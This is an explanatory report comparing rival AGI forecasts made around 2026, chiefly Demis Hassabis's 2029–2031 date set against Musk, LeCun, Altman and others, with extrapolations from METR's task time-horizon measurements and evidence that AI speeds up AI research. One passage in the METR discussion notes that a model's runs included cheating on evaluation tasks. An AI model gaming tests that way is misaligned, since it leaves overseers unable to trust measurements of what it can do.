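# Rival forecasts of artificial general intelligence set against Demis Hassabis's 2029–2030 date in May 2026

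## Hassabis's forecast and the views reported beside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across the whole range of thinking tasks. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, predicted that AGI would arrive around 2030, possibly in 2029. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, had said it was two years away, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks had said it could be 300 years away. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave no date and denied that current systems are intelligent.

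The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that weighs each piece of the input against the others to interpret words in context.

People in the field call a forecast of AGI a timeline. It can be stated as a target date or as a horizon, the number of years from the statement to that date. A forecaster who repeats "2030" every January keeps the target date fixed while the horizon shrinks, but one who repeats "in five years" moves the target date a year later each time. Hassabis has used both forms, which makes it harder to tell when he has changed his mind.

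### What he said in May 2026

McDowell (2026), introducing a conversation with Hassabis at Stanford, describes him as a chess prodigy who went into video games and then neuroscience before pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010. The business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the founders took "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI. According to the biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures, for which Hassabis later received a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

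This record gives his forecast some weight. Hassabis says most people thought the protein problem was at least ten or twenty years from a solution, because experimenters had worked out only about 150,000 structures for a program to learn from, but his team solved it anyway. However, protein folding and Go both offered a clear quantity to optimise. AGI does not, so his success with those problems is weaker evidence about its date than it may seem.

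On 19 May 2026 Hassabis closed the keynote of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, after more than two hours of product announcements. He told the audience that AGI was "now on the horizon" and that people looking back would realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Reece (2026) reproduced the passage on a blog the next day. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that there had been a debate over whether to use this ending, and that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

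"Singularity" usually means a hypothetical moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and, in many versions, begins to improve itself. Hassabis uses the word for a period of history. In a conversation at Stanford the same week, published on 18 June (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), he explained that AGI is the technology and the singularity is the era around its arrival, which he expects to be different enough to count as a new human era. The foothills are the beginning of that era, with "a lot more work" still to do. The line is therefore compatible with AGI being years away, and it doesn't mean that AI systems have started to improve on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in July, when he said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

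Hassabis gave the year in an interview about the keynote, which Axios published as *DeepMind CEO* on 26 May. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030, and now saw 2029 as a possibility. He described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for the much more powerful systems to follow. At Stanford he had given a slightly more precise range of 2030 plus or minus a year. That version matters for comparison with his later statements because it included 2031 as much as 2029, though most headlines gave only the earlier year.

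### Why he thought it was close

His main reason was that agents had begun to work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, choosing actions and using software tools. Hassabis told Albergotti that agents were becoming useful, that coding was "starting to work properly", and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. Google had just shown its Antigravity 2.0 product autonomously building an operating system for less than $1,000, a job that Albergotti estimated would once have taken teams of software engineers months. *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026) recounts an interview in which Hassabis described using AI late at night to make small video games that would previously have taken many months.

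Hassabis said at Stanford that no single result had persuaded him. Several developments had come earlier than he expected, and together they made him want to speak publicly. This is a reasonable way to form a judgement, but it is hard for anyone else to check because he did not list the developments or say when he had expected them. The examples he did give come largely from software, where an agent can quickly find out whether a program runs. Much of his critics' disagreement is about whether the same progress extends to the rest of human thinking.

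According to Axios's paraphrase, he was also increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In an interview with CMSWire early in 2026, he rejected LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end, but he has not claimed that larger LLMs will be enough. He said the only open question was whether LLMs are a key component of AGI or the only one. DeepMind was pursuing both possibilities by enlarging and refining current designs while looking for new ones. He told Albergotti that an AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that video-generating models might be a route to this. He also thinks some breakthroughs are still missing, so his confidence in the path is partly confidence that researchers will make them.

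Hassabis now trusts transformers, but he told the Stanford audience that their effectiveness with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years for him. He had not expected a system to learn so much about language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He attributes this partly to human testers, who approve or reject a model's answers during training and so pass on some of what they know from living in the world.

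His other reason is that AI is speeding up AI research. Hassabis told Axios that the leading laboratories are all pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems materially accelerate their own development. They had not achieved it by May 2026, but he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive and the engineers then build better models. People still direct this work, and faster coding speeds it up only to the extent that coding was the bottleneck. Soft self-improvement is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but Hassabis gave no figure for the gain, so it is unclear how much sooner.

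These are better reasons to doubt the late dates than to pick 2030, which none of them singles out. If agents already work and engineers are getting faster, another ten-year wait is harder to believe. That fits how his forecasts have changed, since the late end of his range has moved earlier by much more than the early end.

The forecast also depends on computing power and competition, which have little to do with algorithms. In an April interview, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). At Stanford he said that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, checking each step, and that AGI would then have come perhaps ten years later. His estimate implies that commercial and national competition may bring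 AGI forward by a decade, and a forecast of 2030 assumes that this competition continues.

Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted his forecast to make governments, economists and the public prepare. At Stanford he said he was always a little astounded that economists were sceptical and asked where AI shows up in GDP. He expects a change ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. He thinks a world of abundance would need a new kind of economic system, and that someone of John Maynard Keynes's stature should be working it out now. He called Mythos, an Anthropic model that had caught businesses and governments unprepared, a "good warning shot". In July he called for an AI standards body, as Deutscher reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

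Hassabis wants others to hurry, which gives him a motive to name an early year, and as the head of an AI laboratory he also has a commercial one. These motives probably count less against his forecast than against his use of the word "singularity", because he was talking about 2030 before he adopted the more provocative vocabulary. At Stanford he criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain" and said the public may suspect motives such as raising money behind their messages. In the same conversation he described the future as hugely uncertain and gave a three-year range for AGI. Those two statements are slightly at odds unless the uncertainty is mainly about what AGI will do to society, which is how most of his remarks there read.

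### How his date has moved

In May 2023, Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that Hassabis had said human-level AI might be just a few years away. Three years later, at Stanford, he said AGI was "only a few years away". The phrase is too vague to count as a failed prediction, and in 2023 he had only said "could". But taken at face value, the second statement puts AGI three years later than the first did.

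His 2025 statements are firmer. TIME reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years, and called this rather pessimistic by industry standards. Altman was predicting it within Donald Trump's second term, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could come as early as 2026. In WIRED's *The Big Interview* the same year, the interviewer recalled that DeepMind was fifteen years into the twenty-year mission it had started with. Hassabis answered that they were "pretty much dead on track", then gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years.

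Particle.news attributes to Hassabis a forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, without saying when he made it. The figure probably grew out of remarks like the one he made to WIRED, which was looser. He put AGI five to ten years from 2025, or between 2030 and 2035, so a 50% chance by 2030 is the most optimistic way to read him.

By December 2025, an Axios headline, *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025), already used the image of a horizon that Hassabis would use in his May keynote. He sounded much more reserved in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists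 and artists. He gave it a 50% chance within the decade, which could mean by 2030 or within ten years, and elsewhere at Davos he again said five to ten years.

Hassabis's view changed less between January and May 2026 than his shift from "nowhere near" to talk of the foothills suggests. "Nowhere near" described the systems of January, and someone can think that current systems fall far short of AGI and still expect it in 2030. His forecast window did change. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he said that AGI was very likely within five years, and by May his range no longer included the years after 2031.

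Hassabis changed jobs between his May forecast and his next one. On 5 August he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The restructuring followed delays to models and a string of prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development.

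Hassabis revised his forecast in October, in a profile for the Wall Street Journal's magazine, which had named him its technology innovator of the year. He now expected AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Journal, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Kanchwala adds that other outlets give different earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed. Converting the forecasts to calendar years resolves most of the confusion.

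| When he spoke | Forecast | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Five to ten years, perhaps a 50% chance | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years; 50% "within the decade" | 2031 to 2036 for the first; 2030 or 2036 for the second |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

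From 2025 to January 2026, Hassabis kept predicting AGI in five to ten years, so his target date slipped slightly later. Over a longer span, the date has stayed the same. DeepMind's twenty-year plan of 2010 pointed to 2030, and Hassabis still said 2030 in May 2026. His range did change that month to include 2029, and 2030 moved from its early edge to its middle.

In the Stanford conversation, which took place in the week of the keynote, Hassabis gave a forecast of "three to five years". Counted from May 2026, that is 2029 to 2031, the same forecast he gave Axios but with the late end of the range included. 澎湃新闻 mistakenly dates the conversation to two months after the April interview and treats the forecast as a new narrowing.

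Hassabis's forecast moved earlier in October, by more than the passing of time explains. The midpoint of three to five years from May 2026 is May 2030, and the midpoint of two to three years from October is April 2029. The middle of his horizon fell by eighteen months, from four years to two and a half. Five of those months had passed since May, and the other thirteen are a change of mind. The early end of the range moved earlier by about seven months, and the late end by nineteen.

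His grounds for the October revision are less clear than his grounds in May. 澎湃新闻 attributes the revision partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and according to its own technical report, its design system more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to other molecules. That would be a fine result for drug design, but it is weak evidence about a system with the full range of human abilities, and the outlet quotes no remark from him that connects the two.

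### Who the press set beside him

On 24 May, five days after the keynote, The Decoder's article *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported Hassabis's views alongside those of two other researchers. LeCun, who had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, had suggested in a LinkedIn post that current LLMs are not intelligent, because a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. The article placed Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, between Hassabis and LeCun, describing him as impressed by the models but not yet ready to call them complete.

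The contrast between Hassabis and LeCun comes partly from The Decoder's placing their views side by side. The article does not present LeCun's LinkedIn post as an answer to the keynote, and his claim concerns what intelligence is and whether LLMs have any, while Hassabis's concerns when AGI will arrive. Both could be right if AGI arrived in 2030 through a system built differently. In January, Kahn's report from Davos grouped the two men together as experts who held that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. It contrasted them with Amodei, who expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. That grouping was also too simple, given what Hassabis told CMSWire about dead ends. His position is somewhere between LeCun's and those of the heads of the rival laboratories, so whom he seems to oppose depends on whose views a journalist reports beside his.

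NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, covered the forecast on 28 May. The summary at the top of its article refers to "experts" cautioning against such timelines, but the body names only one sceptic of Hassabis's date, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured. He was "not too optimistic" about the shortened timeline because, he said, transformers alone cannot reproduce some realistic human behaviour and the supply of original training data is shrinking as generated material spreads. He gave no date of his own. One engineer's doubts do not show a consensus among experts, but both objections have long been discussed in the literature and deserved more than the two sentences NDTV gave them.

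NDTV cites Musk for the opposite view and the shortest timeline. Its summary has him forecasting AGI "possibly within the next two years", which in May 2026 would mean by 2028. But the quotation in the article dates from 2024, when Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years", or by 2026. The summary therefore makes his target date about two years later without any new statement from him. NDTV also cites Musk in support of Padmanabhuni on the shortage of data, since he said at the beginning of 2025 that AI training had already exhausted the sum of human knowledge.

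The other laboratory heads in the article were closer to Hassabis than Musk or Padmanabhuni were. Altman had said at a summit in India in February 2026 that AI could reach superintelligence within two years. NDTV treats superintelligence as roughly equivalent to AGI, although the word normally means something stronger. Amodei expected AI better than humans at almost everything not long after 2027; Kanchwala traces a very similar forecast by him to Davos in January 2025. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke of a wide consensus that AGI would come sooner rather than later. The other laboratory heads in the article broadly shared that view, and by October Hassabis, whom TIME had found pessimistic the year before, had come within about a year of Altman's date.

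Brooks appears in neither article. He gave his figure of 300 years in 2025, before the keynote and without knowing what agents would be doing in the spring of 2026. The views in this dispute therefore come from three different years, and only some are forecasts.

| Holder | Claim | Date first said | Does it contain a date? | Article of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably "next year, within two years" | 2024 | Yes: 2025 or 2026 | NDTV |
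| Dario Amodei | AI better than humans at almost everything | January 2025, in a very similar form | Yes: not long after 2027 | NDTV |
| Sam Altman | Superintelligence could come within two years | February 2026 | Yes: by 2028 | NDTV |
| Rodney Brooks | AGI could be 300 years away | 2025 | Yes: a horizon of 300 years | Neither |
| Yann LeCun | Current LLMs are not intelligent | Undated post, in the news by 24 May 2026; related claim at Davos in January 2026 | No | The Decoder |
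| Oriol Vinyals | Current models are strong but still lack some abilities | In the news by 24 May 2026 | No | The Decoder |
| Srinivas Padmanabhuni | Hassabis's timeline is too short, because of the limits of transformers and of data | May 2026 | No | NDTV |

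## Elon Musk: AGI within about two years

The two-year figure that NDTV gave in May 2026 comes from a remark Musk made in 2024, so he was referring to 2025 or 2026. The figure still fairly summarizes his forecasts, because none of his later ones has put AGI more than two years away.

Musk's forecast was once close to Hassabis's. In 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, as Wadhwa and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported at the time in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. But by April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, according to a passage Marcus (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In December 2025 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AGI would come in 2026. On 31 August 2026 he wrote on X that AI would do anything digital at a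 superhuman level by the end of 2027.

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | Target date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI, most likely | By 2029 | About seven years |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | About 20 months |
| 2024, quoted by NDTV | AGI, in the sense of AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 | One to two years |
| December 2025 | AGI | 2026 | About a year at most |
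| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |

Musk changed his claim as well as his date. In 2024 he compared AI with the intelligence of a single person. His 2026 post excludes work that requires "shaping atoms", which makes the forecast easier to meet because it no longer depends on robots. But it also requires superhuman results at every digital task, which is harder because an AI could outthink any one person overall and still do worse than specialists at some of their jobs. The post was a reply to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. The Free Press Journal lists fields that Musk supposedly named, from coding to legal work and accounting, but it takes the list from a summary circulating on X, and "anything digital" already covers them all.

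### Extrapolating from computing power

Musk explained his reasoning in April 2024, saying that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, in addition to "many, many software breakthroughs."

More hardware lets developers train models with more calculations, and models have generally improved as that number has grown. Better software gets more out of each calculation. The two gains multiply, so a year that brings ten times the hardware and twice the efficiency is equivalent to one that brings twenty times the hardware. Cotra (2026) calls this product "effective compute" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If effective compute keeps growing and ability keeps rising with it, AI will eventually pass human ability, and faster growth will make that happen sooner.

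What the argument lacks is a number for that point. Musk said that the curve "looks insane", but a steep curve gives no date unless one also knows how high it has to go. His own forecast shows the problem. About 20 months separated April 2024 from the end of 2025. Hardware that grows tenfold every year grows about 46-fold in that time, and hardware that grows tenfold every nine months grows about 170-fold. Yet AI did not become smarter than any one human by the deadline. Either the hardware grew more slowly than Musk thought or growth on that scale was not enough. More computing power may still produce better AI, but the curve alone cannot supply the year. (Developers also need something to train on, and Musk himself says that AI has exhausted human knowledge as training data.)

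In the same passage he guessed that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, or about 2029. Hardware trends bear more directly on this guess than on his AGI date, because it concerns a quantity of compute. But testing it would still require a way to convert between chip and brain computation, which he did not give.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

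A better measure would express AI's ability in human terms, and the evaluator METR, a nonprofit, has built one. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. (It has nothing to do with a forecaster's horizon.) According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages their successful times to get the length of each task. Then it runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

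P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For 80% reliability, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to ten hours.

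A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers to the project, such as freelancers, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

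METR published its latest measurement on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a report by The Information, cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. News accounts give four months for the original plot, but the faster rate applies to recent models.

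The length is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are the main difficulty. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR got about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it excluded them and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

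For the November update METR added much longer tasks, which should help, but people still work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of one 40-hour week, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

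An extrapolation from those figures assumes that the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. After m months, it would be 40 × 2^(m/3.6) hours. Musk's date, the end of 2027, is 13.4 months after the starting point, which allows 3.7 doublings. The horizon would then be about 13 times as long, or roughly 525 hours, which is three months of full-time work. The table compares this with the result at the older rate.

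| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at the end of 2027 | About 525 hours, or 13 working weeks | About 150 hours, or just under four weeks |
| Reaches a working month (167 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | End of July 2028 | March 2030 |

The error in the starting point, a factor of 2.3, equals 1.2 doublings, so at the fast rate it moves every date by only about four months. The choice of doubling time moves the last date in the table by 19 months. Whether AI reaches year-long tasks on roughly Musk's timeline or Hassabis's therefore depends mostly on whether the recent pace lasts.

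There are reasons to think this pace won't last. Doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, had already found that rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. The essay's median forecast was three years to AGI, or about early 2029.

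The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens any trend that relies on the years when models were progressing through that range. It probably affects the 2026 trend less, because the best models were well past 30 minutes by then and difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range.

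Sceptics of the trend also have to explain why cautious forecasts have done badly. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she considered it much too conservative, and the working week that METR reported in November is at the top of her range. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but the error favours short dates.

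The bigger gap is between these tasks and the rest of digital work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as with code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. The researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is digital work, so for Musk to be right about 2027, models must become able to do it within about a year. The doubling time for checkable tasks, however short, does not imply that they will.

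Even on research tasks inside the laboratories, AI seems to succeed only when the tasks are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay each date by 18 months if real work were improving at the fast rate. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. This is probably the best quantitative argument against a date of 2027 or 2028. It concerns how soon AI can do messy work reliably, and Naam does not dispute that the benchmark results are improving.

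### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The case for an early date is stronger if progress is speeding up. In May Hassabis saw "soft self-improvement" in his engineers' use of coding agents but gave no figure. METR provided one six months later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

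METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

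METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. This estimate is the weakest part of the public evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Associated Press report published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), says simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds more certain than the ranges METR gave.

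Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Effective compute grows through both hardware and algorithms, and AI mainly helps with algorithms. If the two contributed equally before and hardware keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast to double overall growth. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as hardware, algorithmic progress would have to become two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

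Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, and making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and she estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence, and weighting experiments differently would change her estimate a lot.

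Cotra writes that if such a gain compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than Musk's date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings similarly and stresses that the evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But a bottleneck may appear only after AI has taken over the easier parts of research. Choosing what to investigate could be one, since models did badly at that kind of judgement in November.

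If progress doubles in speed, someone who thought AGI was four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 should expect it in two, as long as the new pace holds. An acceleration of this size is therefore enough to turn a date like Hassabis's into one like Musk's. Halving the dates in the table above as well would count some of the gain twice, because the 3.6-month doubling comes from models that developers built with AI's help.

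### The similar dates of Altman and Amodei

Altman and Amodei run companies with direct access to this kind of evidence and have named dates close to Musk's, but for different milestones. Altman had said only that superintelligence "could" come by early 2028, without giving a probability. In a TIME interview around the beginning of September, which Marcus quotes, he said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen".

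Amodei's dates depend on which ability he means: AGI as early as 2026, AI better than humans at almost everything not long after 2027, and Nobel-level research in several fields by early 2028. He expects AI to be better than all humans at everything "eventually", according to NDTV, but gives no date. Of these dates, only 2026 has nearly passed, and he gave it as the earliest possibility.

### Marcus's objection

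In his September article, written two days after Musk's post, Marcus accuses Musk of repeating his 2024 forecast and "quietly" moving the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus has offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each forecast and says he got no reply. In 2024 the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus suspects a commercial motive because Musk's forecasts so often miss in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. He also blames journalists who repeat each new date without checking the last one.

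The dates support him, even allowing for the change in the claim. Between April 2024 and the end of August 2026, a span of 28 months, Musk's target moved 24 months later, so his horizon shrank by only four months. At that rate, it would take about nine more years to reach zero. Two forecasts are too few to make that figure reliable, but they are enough to show that a Musk forecast of "by the end of next year" is weak evidence about what will happen next year.

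Musk's failure to answer the bets is weaker evidence. A million dollars is trivial to him, so he has little to gain or lose, and "smarter than any one human" would be hard to judge without detailed terms. His commercial motive is a better reason for suspicion, and Altman and Amodei have it too. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that he has exaggerated, and METR, which has no AI model to sell, doesn't share it.

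Musk's record is a good reason to ignore a date that rests on his word, which is how most of the press presents his dates. It doesn't affect the extrapolation, because the doubling time comes from test results. Rebutting someone who reaches 2028 from METR's data requires other evidence, such as Naam's figures or the failure of every AI-designed evaluation.

Marcus does offer some evidence of that kind. He says that AI systems still make things up and have met approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, some of which ordinary people could meet and others only exceptional people could. He also points to weak productivity figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, but productivity may lag well behind what AI can do, so those figures are weak evidence against a forecast about ability. The challenges are more relevant to Musk's forecast about "anything digital",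 which would be false if people were still better at even one digital task at the end of 2027.

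## Yann LeCun: current language models are not intelligent

Yann LeCun rejects the assumption, made in forecasts like Musk's, that AI gets closer to human intelligence as it takes over more human tasks. In a LinkedIn post that The Decoder presented alongside Hassabis's keynote in May 2026, he defined intelligence as solving new problems without prior training, not as accumulated knowledge or learned skill. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that describes intelligence as "what you do when you don't know".

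LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that all LLMs depend on. He was the founding director of Meta's AI research lab and then the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University.

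LeCun's post says that current LLMs are not intelligent, but it gives no date for AGI. It conflicts with Hassabis's forecast only if LLMs will not become intelligent with more development and their replacement will take a long time. LeCun believes both and has argued for them elsewhere.

LeCun also defines intelligence more loosely elsewhere than in the post. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, defines it as the ability to handle new tasks and problems "with no prior training or with minimal training". Allowing minimal training matters a lot because an LLM can often pick up a task from a few examples or a manual in its prompt, which seems to qualify. LeCun's favourite human example, the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, has also spent 17 years seeing, moving and riding in cars. If those years don't count as prior training, it is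 hard to see why an LLM's general training should count against it.

LeCun grants that AI wins mathematical olympiads, whose organisers set new problems every year. He could fairly answer that the problems are new but of a familiar kind. But newness comes in degrees, and so does intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes to measure intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which makes it a matter of degree. LLMs may score badly on that measure, but they don't score zero. Evidence of how badly they score includes ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, and the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

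### What he has said about dates

LeCun told his audience at Brown that there was "no question" machines would eventually overtake people in every domain where humans are intelligent, though it would take "a while", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026).

LeCun came closest to giving a date in the same lecture. He said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Five years from the lecture is April 2031, so his best case rules out most of the range that Hassabis gave a month later, 2029 to 2031, and all of the two to three years that Hassabis gave in October. The two men therefore disagree about the date, although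 LeCun has not said when he expects AGI to arrive.

LeCun's reason was that for 70 years AI has always been harder than researchers expected. That history is a sensible starting point for any forecast, but it carries less weight because recent forecasts have underestimated progress in software, as Cotra found when models reached the top of her range for 2026.

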